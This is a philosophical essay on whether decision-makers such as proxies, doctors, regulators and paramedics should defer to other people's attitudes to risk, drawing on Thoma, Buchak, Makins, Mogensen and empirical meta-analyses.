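Psychologists and economists have compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a review by Pavel Atanasov, who combined 28 results from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. People chose slightly more cautiously for others, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. The difference was 0.33 when the choices involved possible losses and was not significant when they involved only gains.

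A larger review, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. In medical decisions, people took more risks for themselves than for others, as Bovens would expect. In decisions about personal relationships, they were more cautious for themselves. In decisions about money, they were more cautious for themselves when researchers described the options as gains, and more willing to take risks for themselves when the options were described as losses.

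In *Decision making for others involving risk*, Polman and Wu (2020) also carried out a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. Some of the earlier studies they mention had found that people take more risks for others, while some had found no such effect. According to Thoma, their review reports shifts towards caution in some settings and towards risk in others. It also found that people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose.

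Thoma takes this as a sign that people do not follow a strong norm of deference. They also don't consistently add caution or use the attitude they apply to themselves. She observes that, of the three views, only the permissive one avoids implying that people regularly fail in their obligations when they take risks for others.

This is a weak reason to accept the permissive view, because people neglect many real duties. There are also several possible explanations for the gap between what people predict and what they choose. Someone might believe that she ought to defer but not trust her prediction, or not think about it when she chooses. Someone else might set her prediction aside because she believes that everyone ought to be cautious with other people's lives. An average difference of zero also doesn't show that individuals use the same attitude for others as for themselves, since shifts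 in opposite directions cancel out.

Evidence about what people think they ought to do is more relevant. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo argues that most earlier experiments recorded what participants preferred, which may differ from their moral judgment if, for example, they are squeamish about an option they think is right. Yeo therefore asked participants whether they morally had to choose the safe option, had to choose the risky one, or could choose either.

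In Yeo's first study, some participants considered a ship's captain who could save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Others considered a similar choice about a toxic gas. In both cases, caution was the least popular answer, although the answers did not differ significantly from an even three-way split. In a second study, a passer-by finds a single person poisoned and unconscious, and can give an antidote that is certain to provide 9 more years of life or one with a 90% chance of providing 10. The 97 participants with usable answers were divided about evenly. When the same choice was about how a gas would harm one person, significantly more of them than an even split would predict thought either option was allowed. Changing the 90% chance to 10%, and the safe option to match, made no significant difference in either study.

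The permissive view allows the passer-by to give either antidote. So does the view that everyone must be risk-neutral, because both antidotes provide 9 years on average. Yeo acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish between these views. If the safe antidote provided 8.9 years instead, the risk-neutral view would require the risky one, while the permissive view would still allow either.

About two-thirds of the people who considered the antidotes thought that a particular one was obligatory, though they disagreed about which. So most of this group did not share the permissive view, even when they knew nothing about the patient's attitude. This finding deserves only modest weight, because about half of the 400 people Yeo recruited for the first study failed an attention check, and fewer than half of the 400 in the second gave usable answers.

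### Proxies, regulators and people with aims of their own

The sister chooses for the patient as a proxy, making a decision that the patient would normally make herself. A health minister who decides which treatments to fund also chooses for patients, but none of them could have made that decision alone. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger for a proxy, who may even have agreed to follow instructions. Bovens's obstetrician likewise follows the other doctor's attitude when she sees herself as carrying out that woman's decision. The permissive view is therefore hardest to accept for a proxy who knows what the other person would have chosen.

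A decision-maker has more discretion in regulation, where a single policy often covers people with different attitudes to risk and the regulator cannot follow all of them. This gives her a reason to adopt some common attitude, but it does not follow that she should adopt her own. If a ministry approved a vaccine under a bold minister and withdrew it under a timid one, though neither the evidence nor what the public wanted had changed, people could fairly object that their safety depended on one person's temperament.

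Regulators may also have reasons for apparent caution other than an attitude to risk. Bovens discusses breast cancer screening in Britain, which lowers the share of women aged 50 to 70 who die of the disease from 2% to 1.5%, but leads another 1.5% to have treatment they would never have needed. Many women decline screening when they see these figures, yet it saves about 1,300 lives a year. Bovens has some sympathy for intensive screening even against the wishes of most women, because it avoids an outcome in which some die while others do well. He is less willing to impose strict alcohol laws because drinkers have some control over their risk, even though the same table of probabilities and utilities could represent both policies.

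People also expose others to risk while pursuing their own aims. Suppose a builder is extending his house and has to dig near his neighbour's water pipe. One method is certain to cut off her water for 2 days. Another has a 10% chance of cutting it off for 18 days and otherwise doesn't affect it. If each day without water is equally bad for her, the figures are the same as for the two treatments. Under the permissive view, the builder can justify the first method with r(p) = p² and the second with r(p) = p, so he can adopt whichever attitude supports the cheaper method. The sister is also free to choose either attitude, but she doesn't have this incentive to abuse that freedom.

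A defender of the permissive view could insist that the builder use the attitude he sincerely has. This stops him from picking whichever attitude suits him, but the problem remains. Suppose a third method costs him more and leaves the pipe alone, while a cheap one has a 1% chance of cutting off the neighbour's water for 18 days. Her average loss is 0.18 days. The risk counts as a loss of about 0.36 days under the cautious r(p) = p², and about 0.09 under the bold r(p) = √p. When comparing the danger to her with his own saving, a bold builder therefore gives it a quarter of the weight that a cautious one does. If he goes ahead, he keeps the saving and she gets nothing in return for the risk, whereas the patient whose sister chooses boldly at least has a 90% chance of keeping two more years.

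The permissive view does seem weaker here, but mainly when it is used to defend boldness. The builder may be as cautious as he likes, because he pays the extra cost of protecting the pipe. A proxy's caution can instead leave the patient worse off, since choosing Treatment 1 gives up 0.2 of a life-year on average.

Drivers may expose pedestrians to small risks without finding out how they feel about risk, but this permission does not let drivers apply their own attitudes without limit. The speed limit is the same for bold and timid drivers. A timid driver may usually go a little slower, but being less worried about accidents does not entitle a bold driver to exceed the limit.

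In many cases, a risky activity benefits both those who impose the risk and those exposed to it. A company may build a chemical plant for profit, but the people who live nearby may also get jobs or cheaper medicines. Too much caution would then deprive them of some of these benefits, so the company could not treat caution as a sacrifice that only its owners make. How much risk the residents would accept for the benefits depends partly on their attitudes, and the company can ask them, just as the builder can ask his neighbour.

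## When a person's attitude to risk is known, must it be followed?

Suppose the neighbour tells the builder that she would rather go without water for two days than face a 10% chance of going without it for eighteen. He may ignore this under the permissive view, but not under the deferential one. The case for deference is easiest to examine in medicine, where one patient often bears nearly all the consequences, so nobody has to balance her attitude against anyone else's. Some defenders of deference argue that a patient's attitude to risk helps determine which treatments are good for her, so anyone who wants to do her good must take it into account. Others argue that the choice is hers, and that acting on someone else's attitude fails to respect this even if it does her no harm.

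### A bad bet that may be good for someone

*Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (Buchak 2016) makes the argument from interests using early trials of possible cures for HIV. People with HIV can take antiretroviral drugs, but these have limits, burdens and costs, so researchers are still looking for a cure. In some trials, volunteers must stop taking their drugs for a time. *Addressing the Conundrum of Risk/Benefit Assessment* (Henderson, Peay and colleagues 2017) describes the risk of early trials as uncertain and potentially high, and the chance of medical benefit as minimal. If only their health is considered, volunteers seem to be taking a bad bet.

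Buchak distinguishes several reasons why someone with HIV might join a cure trial. He may want to help other people with HIV, contribute to science, or be free of daily pills. He may think a cure much likelier than it is, perhaps because of how the researchers describe the study. Or he may have the odds right and care more about what happens if the trial works than about what happens if it doesn't. Overestimating the chance of a cure is a factual mistake, but giving more weight to the good outcome is an attitude to risk, which need not be a mistake if Buchak is right about rationality.

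In a hypothetical trial, a volunteer has a 1% chance of a cure that he values as much as five extra years of life. Otherwise he loses the equivalent of a tenth of a year. He loses about 0.05 of a year on average by joining. If his risk function is r(p) = √p, he gives the 1% chance a weight of 0.1, so the trial is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 5.1 = 0.41 to him and he should join. If it is r(p) = p², the trial is worth about −0.1 and he should stay out.

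Buchak claims that joining is both rational for the bold volunteer and in his interest. When neither option is better in every outcome, she thinks we can't say which one serves his interests until we know how he weighs the good cases against the bad. A researcher who lets him join is therefore not putting his freedom above his welfare. Buchak would let people join only if the trial is worth it given their own attitudes to risk, provided those attitudes are reasonable. Compared with a rule based on averages, this would admit some bolder volunteers and exclude some cautious ones. Ethics committees, which approve trials before anyone has volunteered, should ask whether some reasonable people would join, and researchers should then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for the trial.

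To follow people's attitudes to risk, researchers must first find out what they are, and Buchak suggests several methods, including hypothetical choices. Suppose two people don't know whether they have HIV, and they dislike pills and flu-like symptoms equally. A treatment would reduce the number of pills they need if they are infected, but would make them ill if they are not. A person who would accept two months of illness for this is more cautious than one who would accept only two weeks, because he gives up more if he is uninfected to be better off if he is infected. Researchers could also ask volunteers about risks they have taken and whether they approve of having taken them, or ask their doctors or spouses. The questions should be about health rather than money. If a volunteer's answer changes when the same result is described as a loss from his life before HIV instead of a gain on his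 life now, he should say which description he thinks is right.

A researcher who would never join such a trial herself may be uneasy about enrolling someone bolder, much as Bovens's decision-maker does not want a bad outcome to happen while she is responsible. Buchak answers that refusing the volunteer also takes away his chance of a cure, and that the researcher can't justify this by sparing him a danger he is willing to face. The researcher's greater medical knowledge helps her judge how likely each result is, but once she has explained this to the volunteer, she has no special authority on whether the gamble is worth taking.

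Buchak also has to explain why people look down on lottery players if boldness can be reasonable. She thinks that many players overestimate their chances, that many are not bold in other parts of their lives, and that playing repeatedly makes the average loss almost certain. None of this need apply to someone who joins one trial. But the researcher repeats the gamble, because she enrols many people. With the figures above, a thousand volunteers could expect to gain about 50 years in total from ten cures, while the others would lose 99 years in total. Buchak replies that no volunteer gets the average result, and that each thinks the gamble is good for him. She accepts that the effects on research and society need more discussion, as does the worry that bolder social groups would supply most of the volunteers.

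The sister can learn less from these trials than it may seem. A volunteer consents for himself, and letting a person run a risk requires less justification than exposing him to it on the grounds that he would have agreed. Many volunteers may not be bold, either. BMJ's *Risks, Benefits, and Taking Participants' Values Seriously* (2019) notes that many people with HIV express strong altruism and solidarity, and argues that review committees should protect people from joining by mistake but should not try to correct their values or priorities. An altruist who joins may be maximising expected utility in the ordinary way, once the benefits to others are counted. Admitting him then requires deference to his values rather than to his attitude to risk, and hardly anyone in this debate disputes deference to values.

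### Acting for someone against her will

Respect for a patient's will doesn't depend on whether the risk is good for her. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, points out that advance directives, in which people record how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide, carry legal weight even when they seem unwise. A doctor who respects an unconscious patient's autonomy tries to approximate the choice the patient would have made. Her attitude to risk partly determines that choice, so Makins thinks the doctor has to follow it too. He also cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions.

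The cautious choice is sometimes to intervene. Makins imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling disease. The only treatment cures the disease but does nothing for the harmless condition, and it has unpleasant side effects either way. Withholding it gives the best outcome if the patient has the harmless condition and the worst if she has the disease, so a cautious patient may want the treatment even if she probably doesn't need it.

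In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) connects deference with the ethics of paternalism. He borrows Daniel Groll's account, on which I act paternalistically if I act for your sake but don't treat your will as authoritative about what I should do for you. The sister would be acting paternalistically in this sense if she chose Treatment 2 for the patient because she would take it herself.

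Many philosophers also require that the paternalist think badly of the other person's ability to look after herself, but the sister considers the patient's caution just as rational as her own boldness. Mogensen allows that "paternalism" may then be the wrong word, but he thinks a central part of the wrong remains, because the sister still puts her own judgment in place of the patient's. He argues that her lack of condescension makes this substitution harder to justify, even if it may also make it easier to accept. A doctor who overrides a patient's refusal because the patient has misunderstood a drug at least claims to know something the patient doesn't, while the sister can say only that she would have chosen differently.

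Mogensen borrows the simpler account from Groll but notes that Groll ends up preferring a definition on which the paternalist must expect the other person to judge badly. Groll isn't sure whether this definition should replace the simpler account or add to it, and he concedes that it explains less well what is wrong with paternalism when the choice is clearly the other person's to make. The simpler account therefore seems better for a proxy, who makes a choice that is clearly someone else's. But it doesn't settle whether a person's attitude to risk belongs to the part of her will that others have to respect.

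### Has the lucky patient lost anything?

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma asks what kind of attitude an attitude to risk is. Suppose the sister gives the cautious patient Treatment 2, and it goes well, so the patient loses no years. Did the sister's choice fail to serve any of the patient's ends?

If Buchak is right that an attitude to risk is merely instrumental, a way of pursuing what one wants, the patient has lost nothing. She wanted years of life and has all of them, though she would have pursued them differently. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, she also cared about the chances themselves. She wanted not to be in danger of losing 18 years, and her sister put her in that danger, so she has lost something even though the danger passed. The same holds on Weirich's view of risk.

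When people value chances in this way, anyone who should defer to their values should also defer to their attitudes to risk. If the sister ought to consider how much the patient minds pain, she ought also to consider how much the patient minds being in danger. It makes no difference here why the patient's values matter. Some philosophers think that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well, others that our wants are the best evidence of what does, and others that we owe it to people to respect their wants whether or not this benefits them. Thoma finds no reason under any of these accounts to include a wish about years of life but exclude a wish about chances.

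The argument from interests seems to fail on Buchak's own theory. The sister pursued the patient's ends by a rational method, and if only the patient's good matters, it is hard to see what more she owed the patient. Mogensen agrees that if good outcomes are all that matters morally, Buchak's theory gives us no clear reason to defer. Buchak therefore defends deference by appeal to people's interests, while holding the theory of risk attitudes that least supports this defence.

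She could reply that the good result is irrelevant. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has lost nothing, but it was still against his interest to take the risk. We need a way to judge a gamble before anyone knows how it will turn out, and how the lucky patient ends up doesn't provide one. This reply seems right, but drunk driving is a bad gamble by any reasonable attitude to risk, so the example doesn't show that we must judge a gamble by the person's own attitude.

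The argument from respect might still work on Buchak's theory, since people may deserve respect for how they pursue their ends as well as for the ends themselves. Thoma doubts this, and gives the example of a shopper choosing between two lettuces that seem equally good, who takes the left one because he habitually takes the left of any two equivalent things. This habit is a way of choosing among means to his end, but he has no good reason to keep to it, and someone who shops for him and brings home the right-hand lettuce shows him no disrespect. If attitudes to risk are like this habit, the sister has no duty to follow the patient's. Makins considers a similar objection, that nobody expects a doctor to copy a patient's way of making up her mind, whether she decides quickly, agonises or writes lists of pros and cons.

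The comparison with the lettuce is weaker than it looks, because the shopper considers the two lettuces equally good, while the patient prefers Treatment 1. The shopper wouldn't pay a penny extra for the lettuce on the left. If the patient's risk function is p², she would accept a certain loss of up to 3.42 years to avoid Treatment 2, well over a year more than she would lose with Treatment 1. People don't give up that much of what they ultimately value for the sake of an arbitrary habit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that other people may disregard her caution, although they might still be free to.

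### Character, resolutions and bolder proxies

Attitudes to risk might deserve respect because they are part of someone's character. A person who has always been careful, and thinks of herself that way, could feel that a gamble taken on her behalf didn't fit with how she has lived. Thoma mentions this possibility without developing it. It seems plausible for some people, but others think about their own caution as little as the shopper thinks about his habit.

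Murray and Buchak (2019) argue in *Risk and motivation* that neither our desires nor our judgments about reasons settle how much risk to take, so we have to settle it by an act of will. On this view, an attitude to risk is a kind of intention, a policy that a person adopts for weighing the possibility of a good outcome against the possibility of a bad one. It is more than a habit because the person has decided on it.

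However, a resolution normally binds only the person who makes it. If I resolve to take the stairs instead of the lift, a friend who delivers a parcel to my flat may still take the lift. Thoma draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that we are under pressure to stick to our plans because we aim to govern ourselves. That aim doesn't seem to apply when somebody else acts for us. But the patient's resolution may cover more than her own actions. If she has decided not to let her life depend on a gamble, it makes little difference who does the gambling. Such a resolution resembles an advance directive, and the sister has more reason to follow it than my friend has to take the stairs.

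Thoma credits Ittay Nissan-Rozen with raising a further problem for deference. People generally want a proxy to pursue their ends, but they may not want her to adopt their attitude to risk. A cautious person might tolerate a more daring proxy, or even prefer one. Some people hire a bold investment manager because they know they would lose their nerve managing the money themselves, and a manager who copied their caution would defeat that purpose. Part of their caution may come from the strain of having to decide, which the manager now bears.

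### The attitude a patient would rather have

Makins similarly argues that doctors should defer to the risk attitudes patients endorse on reflection, a view he repeats in his reply to critics, *Defending deference* (2023). He describes one patient who always plays it safe with her health but wishes she didn't, because she can see what she misses as a result, and another who habitually takes risks and considers himself foolhardy. It would be strange for a doctor to say that respecting these patients required her to act on attitudes they dislike in themselves.

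He thinks this also answers the objection about merely instrumental attitudes. Even if the patient's caution is not itself a desire, she can have desires about it. If she wants her doctors to make medical decisions cautiously, a doctor who gambles on her behalf frustrates that desire, whatever the result. This answer works only for patients who have such desires, so the objection still stands for those who have never thought about it.

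Makins's rule is also harder to apply than plain deference. A doctor can often find out what a patient would choose, but finding out what attitude to risk she would like to have takes a longer conversation, which is impossible if she is unconscious. The patient may also doubt her wish to be bolder, and it isn't clear how many layers of second thoughts the doctor should explore. *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* (2023) argues that these difficulties are practical and potentially ethical, especially in mental health care. For example, someone with severe anxiety may disown her caution one week and defend it the next, and a doctor who picks one of these as her real view is making a judgment that the rule was meant to leave to her.

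Paternalism is a risk here too. If a patient who is awake and competent refuses a risky operation, her wish to be braver gives her doctor a reason to talk to her about it, but doesn't entitle the doctor to operate. Makins's refinement seems most useful when the patient can't decide and those close to her know both how she tended to choose and how she felt about it. Even then, it should probably go further, because a person may be glad that she is careful and still want a proxy who is less so. The proxy most needs to know which attitude the person would want others to use when they decide for her.

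### When neither treatment is better for her

In an unpublished 2021 handout, which Thoma describes, Jacob Nebel and Buchak offer an account of when a gamble is good for someone, without referring to her own attitude to risk. On this account, if people with reasonable attitudes to risk could disagree about which of two gambles to prefer, it is indeterminate which is better for her, even if she strongly prefers one.

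The two treatments are probably a case of this kind, since reasonable people could surely give the 90% chance of losing nothing a weight above or below 0.889, the weight at which the treatments are equally good. Now suppose that Treatment 2 had a 50% chance of taking 18 years. Only someone who gave the 50% chance of losing nothing a weight above 0.889 would still choose it, and even r(p) = √p gives that chance a weight of only 0.71. If no reasonable person would give it so much weight, Treatment 1 is better for every patient, including a reckless one who would prefer Treatment 2.

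This is a large change from the paper on HIV trials, where the volunteer's attitude determined what was in his interest. If the later proposal is correct, the sister doesn't make the patient worse off, in any definite sense, by choosing Treatment 2. Thoma thinks the proposal fits her conclusion that concern for a person's good does not require deference to a merely instrumental attitude.

But under the proposal, the sister can't defend Treatment 2 by saying that it is better for the patient, because that isn't definitely true either. If her only aim is to act for the patient's sake, and the patient's good doesn't settle the matter, the patient's preference is the most obvious thing left to go by. Following it does the patient no definite harm, and the sister doesn't seem to have a reason to ignore it. This is a reasonable case for deference, though a weaker one than Buchak's original argument.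 If Treatment 1 were much more expensive, or used up a drug that other patients needed, those considerations might outweigh the patient's preference, since overriding it wouldn't make the patient definitely worse off.

### When the duty is strongest

Buchak requires deference when we know the other person's wishes and those wishes are well-informed, not irrational, and not for something objectively more harmful than an alternative. Makins is more cautious about the condition on irrationality. He notes that people may make medical choices for themselves that others consider irrational, but he doesn't claim that a doctor choosing for them must do the same.

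These conditions are sensible, but they don't distinguish between an attitude that the patient wants others to act on and one that she merely has. A proxy's duty seems strongest when the patient has said what she wants done about risks of this kind, especially if she also minds the danger itself. To find out whether she does, the proxy could ask her, while she is well, whether she would object to having been put at risk even if she knew that it had ended happily. Her answer may not be clear. Thoma cites experimental work by Haim Cohen and colleagues as possible evidence that people's attitudes combine a dislike of danger with a way of pursuing other ends, and she warns that the two will be hard to tell apart in practice.

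Officials are not proxies, but they may still have a reason to defer, since many liberals think the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another. Thoma leaves open whether this neutrality covers merely instrumental attitudes. But it would be odd for a state to let citizens decide what they want from life and then insist on one way of weighing the chances of getting it.

The builder isn't acting for his neighbour's sake, so he can't be a paternalist towards her in Groll's sense, but this hardly helps him. If she minds the danger to her water supply, the cheaper, riskier method makes her worse off even if the pipe survives, and he is imposing that harm for his own benefit. If her caution is merely instrumental, he may be able to say that neither method is definitely worse for her. But he should not expect her to accept this as a reason for using the cheaper method after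 she has told him which she prefers.

The unconscious patient's sister has less evidence to guide her than the builder does. The patient left no instructions, and the sister is only fairly sure that the patient would have taken Treatment 1. If that is all she knows, she should probably choose Treatment 1, since her only reason to choose otherwise is her own boldness. The sister would have a stronger reason to choose Treatment 2 if she remembered the patient saying that she had always been too careful and hoped someone braver would decide for her if it ever came to that.

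## What should be done when a person's attitude to risk is unknown?

Suppose a paramedic has to choose between the two treatments for an unconscious stranger. The figures are the same as before, and she assumes that he values each year of life equally, but she has no idea how he feels about risk. If she ought to follow his attitude to risk, she needs a rule for when she can't find out what it is.

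On the deferential view as Thoma describes it, the paramedic should use her best guess about the person's attitude to risk. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, a decision-maker must use the person's own attitude if she knows it, and must otherwise choose as if he had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. This rule is meant to err towards caution, whereas a best guess may err in either direction.

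### The most cautious reasonable person

Buchak illustrates the rule with an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder. He has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, with equal probability. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and in mild pain if he has pulled a muscle. Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for his own shoulder. But she thinks you should use ice when choosing for the acquaintance, whatever you would choose for yourself. If you applied heat, he could criticise you even if it worked and he would have chosen it himself.

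She argues that you may choose an option for a stranger only if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky, because the stranger might be a reasonable person who would reject it. If you follow this rule and things go badly, he can't complain that he would have given more weight to avoiding the bad outcome, since no reasonable person would have given it more.

The rule is only as definite as the limit of reasonable caution. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) extends the principle to future generations and offers a rough figure for this limit, which Buchak calls very speculative. She thinks a reasonable person could count the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. The two weights add up to 1, so the worse half gets 5/6 and the better half gets 1/6, which makes the risk function r(0.5) = 1/6.

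At this limit, an even chance of 12 extra years of life or none is worth only 2 certain years, although the average is 6. An even-chance bet is worth taking only if the possible gain is at least five times the possible loss. To apply the limit to the shoulder, we can score relief as 0, mild pain as −3, moderate pain as −5 and intense pain as −7:

Heat: −7 + 1/6 × 7 = −5.83

Ice: −5 + 1/6 × 2 = −4.67

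Heat has the better average, −3.5 against −4, but ice is better at the limit. Buchak adds that you should switch to heat if a pulled muscle is unlikely enough. How unlikely depends on the rest of the risk function. In the same essay she mentions r(p) = p²·⁵, which gives the worse half of outcomes nearly five times the weight of the better half. With that function and these scores, heat becomes the better choice once the chance of a spasm passes about 63%.

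The same function gives the 90% chance of losing no years a weight of 0.77, well below the 0.889 at which the two treatments are equally good. Treatment 2 is then as bad as a certain loss of 4.17 years, so the paramedic must choose Treatment 1.

Buchak acknowledges that her limit is far more cautious than most people. She thinks it still allows some boldness, unlike a rule based only on the worst outcome, which she considers unreasonable. She supports the figure by noting that it roughly matches how people in Nord's study of medical choices weighed the worse-off half of a group against the better-off half. But that study measured how people think benefits should be shared, so it isn't evidence of how cautious a reasonable person can be.

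### How much evidence is enough?

The paramedic may still know how people in general feel about risk. Buchak compares the paramedic's position to buying ice cream for a friend without knowing whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavour is the default, so you may choose arbitrarily or go by a vague memory of what he once ordered. With risk, Buchak thinks caution is the default and departing from it requires a strong reason. In her 2017 paper, she held that if a sizeable minority would refuse a risk, most people's willingness to take it is not a strong enough reason to take it for a stranger.

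Two years later Buchak was less sure. Someone might object that we should assume the stranger has the attitude typical of people like him, and that we could then answer his complaint by saying we reasonably thought he would want the risk. Buchak doesn't say whether this is a good answer. She says the Risk Principle already allows us to use information about people like him if it gives us enough evidence of his attitude.

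Suppose four out of five patients like the stranger would choose Treatment 2. If the paramedic may rely on this figure, she can give him Treatment 2, and the cautious default will rarely apply to people whose group we have good data on. If she may not, she must give him Treatment 1 even though she believes he would probably have chosen Treatment 2. Ignoring the figure is hard to defend as a form of deference, because relying on it would give more patients the treatment they want.

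### Complaints about too much caution

Buchak's argument covers only complaints that a choice was too bold. Suppose you apply ice, and the acquaintance turns out to have a spasm. He is now in moderate pain, and he would have risked heat, which would have relieved him. On the scores above, your choice left him 5 points worse off than he could have been. Applying heat to a pulled muscle would have left him only 4 points worse off. Yet Buchak thinks that you have a good answer to the complaint about ice but not to the one about heat.

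Buchak's explanation starts from the idea that a choice needs justifying whenever another choice would have turned out better. If you used ice on a spasm, you can say that it might have been a pulled muscle, and that heat would then have caused intense pain. If you used heat on a pulled muscle, you can say that it might have been a spasm, but this sounds irresponsible to someone in intense pain. She concludes that we owe people a stronger justification the worse off they end up. We still owe some justification to those who end up well, so we can't consider only the worst outcome.

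This describes the intuition accurately, but a risk-neutral critic would reject the step from "worse off" to "stronger justification", and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* objects that Buchak leaves the asymmetry unexplained. Buchak says in the climate essay that she does not know why it exists, but defends it as a fair description of our practices. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but does not need permission to fix the seatbelts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

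The example is less helpful than it looks because a risk-neutral driver might well fix the seatbelts too, since being late is a small inconvenience and a crash could be fatal. A better test would be a case where the delay made the passengers lose something important, such as a job or a place on an organ transplant list. It would then be much less obvious that the driver could wait without asking them.

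The asymmetry is more convincing when the decision-maker could leave people alone. The builder's neighbour has a claim against him if he endangers her water supply, but no claim that he should take chances to improve it. If he doesn't know her attitude, he should therefore be careful. The paramedic can't leave the stranger alone in this sense, because he loses years or risks losing them whatever she does. The stranger could also complain that she used an attitude at the edge of the reasonable, one that she knew hardly anybody has. This complaint seems fair, although the attitude was reasonable.

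### People who are already badly off

A cautious choice can also leave someone with a bad life. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that we may sometimes choose a bold option for another person even if it is worse for her on average. Hecht thinks this is easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. Thoma reports a more specific version of the argument, in which a bold choice is permissible if it gives someone a chance at the minimally decent life she is entitled to.

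Suppose a decent life begins at 10 on some scale of well-being. A safe option would leave a woman at 4 for certain, while a bold one has a 30% chance of raising her to 11 and otherwise leaves her at 0. The bold option is worth 3.3 on average, and only about 0.5 when the 30% chance is weighted by r(p) = p²·⁵, so both risk neutrality and the Risk Principle favour the safe one. Hecht's proposal still permits a decision-maker to choose the bold one.

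Hecht agrees that the justification must be one the woman could accept however the gamble turns out. If the gamble fails, the decision-maker can tell her that nothing else could have given her a decent life. She might still complain that she would rather have had 4 than 0. But if he chooses the safe option, she can complain that he denied her the only chance she had of a decent life. Buchak needs the cautious choice to be the one that nobody can fault, but in this case the woman can fault it.

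Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from vulnerability. He considers companies and aid agencies whose decisions expose poor people to risk, such as a factory owner deciding whether to build one emergency exit or two. The workers have far more to lose than the owner but far less control. Jonker first recommends that people exposed to a risk take part in the decision where this is feasible and makes the decision responsive to their attitudes.

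Asking people about their attitudes to risk may not be enough, because they have reasons to misreport them. A worker who needs the job may seem more willing to accept danger than she is, and so may a village that wants its project to win aid. A decision can also change the attitudes it is supposed to respect, as when someone moves from farm work to a factory. When involving people in the decision is impractical or unreliable, Jonker proposes a "Vulnerability Veto". If two options have the same expected effect on well-being, the decision-maker must choose the one whose worst outcome for vulnerable people is less bad. His reason is that a single loss can trap someone in lasting poverty and take away many of the lives she might have chosen.

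Hecht's and Jonker's views are partly compatible. Jonker's workers may fall into poverty, while Hecht's argument is about people who are already below a decent standard of living and might rise above it. One could consistently protect the first group from losses and let the second group gamble for a better life. The views still conflict when someone below that standard could fall much further, as in the example above, where the safe option is also better on average. How cautious we should be depends partly on what the good and bad outcomes would mean for the person's life, and a single default attitude leaves this out unless the utilities already reflect it.

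### When the probabilities are also unknown

So far, the decision-maker has known the probabilities. Decision theorists call it "ambiguity" when she doesn't. Jabarian's *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2019) describes a doctor whose patient, Ann, will go blind without treatment. An established treatment has a 50% chance of curing her. A new one will either cure her or do nothing, and nobody can say how likely a cure is. Someone averse to ambiguity prefers the established treatment only because its chance of success is known.

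Thoma notes that Stefánsson treats ambiguity aversion as another kind of risk aversion and extends the Risk Principle to cover it. Presumably, if Ann's doctor doesn't know how she feels about ambiguity, he should assume she dislikes it as much as a reasonable person could, and use the established treatment.

Jabarian's objection to ambiguity aversion targets a related theory by Rowe and Voorhoeve, who count unknown probabilities as a burden on the patient. He imagines a treatment that requires two doses, each represented by a draw from an urn of 100 black and white balls, with the doctor replacing the ball each time. The treatment works if the two balls match. The urn for the familiar medicine has 50 balls of each colour, so the chance of a match is 50%. The urn for the new medicine has an unknown mixture. If 80 of its balls are black, the chance of a match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and no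 mixture gives a chance below 50%. Using the new medicine twice is therefore never worse and usually better, but a doctor who avoids ambiguity seems to have to use the familiar one.

This is a good objection to avoiding ambiguity one dose at a time. A doctor who considers both doses together can see that the new medicine gives at least as good a chance whatever the mixture, and choose it while remaining averse to ambiguity. Stefánsson could keep the extension in that form, but would still need to answer patients who complain that the doctor denied them a promising new treatment.

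### Sharing between possible selves

Buchak has since tried to explain the asymmetry. In an unpublished manuscript from 2021, which Thoma describes, Buchak treats a risky choice for one person as a matter of distributive justice among that person's possible future selves. The acquaintance with the bad shoulder has two such selves, one with a spasm and one with a pulled muscle. Heat gives the first 0 and the second −7, while ice gives them −5 and −3. If these were two separate people, many of us would choose ice for them even though the total is slightly lower, because it spares one of them the worst pain.

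On this account, the strength of a person's complaint depends on both how much he loses and how badly off he is. The self with the spasm loses 5 points if we choose ice, and the self with the pulled muscle loses 4 if we choose heat. But the second self ends up worse off, so if the worse-off have priority, his smaller loss can matter more.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that only one of the selves will ever exist. If we gave heat to two people, one with each injury, one of them would certainly suffer intense pain. If we give it to one person whose injury is unknown, there is an even chance that nobody will, and the same person bears the risk and may get the relief. A defender of the account has to show that merely possible people can have claims against each other, or that the comparison works without such claims.

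Thoma asks why the same reasoning would not also apply when we know the person's attitude. If the acquaintance's worst-off possible self has a claim to special concern, that self seems to have it even when we know the acquaintance is bold about risk. We would then have to apply ice against the acquaintance's known wishes, contrary to the first half of the Risk Principle.

Buchak's 2017 paper suggests that if you know the acquaintance would accept the risk for the chance of relief, you can tell him afterwards that it was worth it to him. Each of his possible selves can accept this because each is the person who had that attitude. One person's willingness to gamble could not justify a loss to someone else in the same way. This seems to be a real difference between the two problems, but it makes deference depend on the person's authority over his own life. Concern for the worst-off self then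 explains only what we should do when we don't know how he would use that authority.

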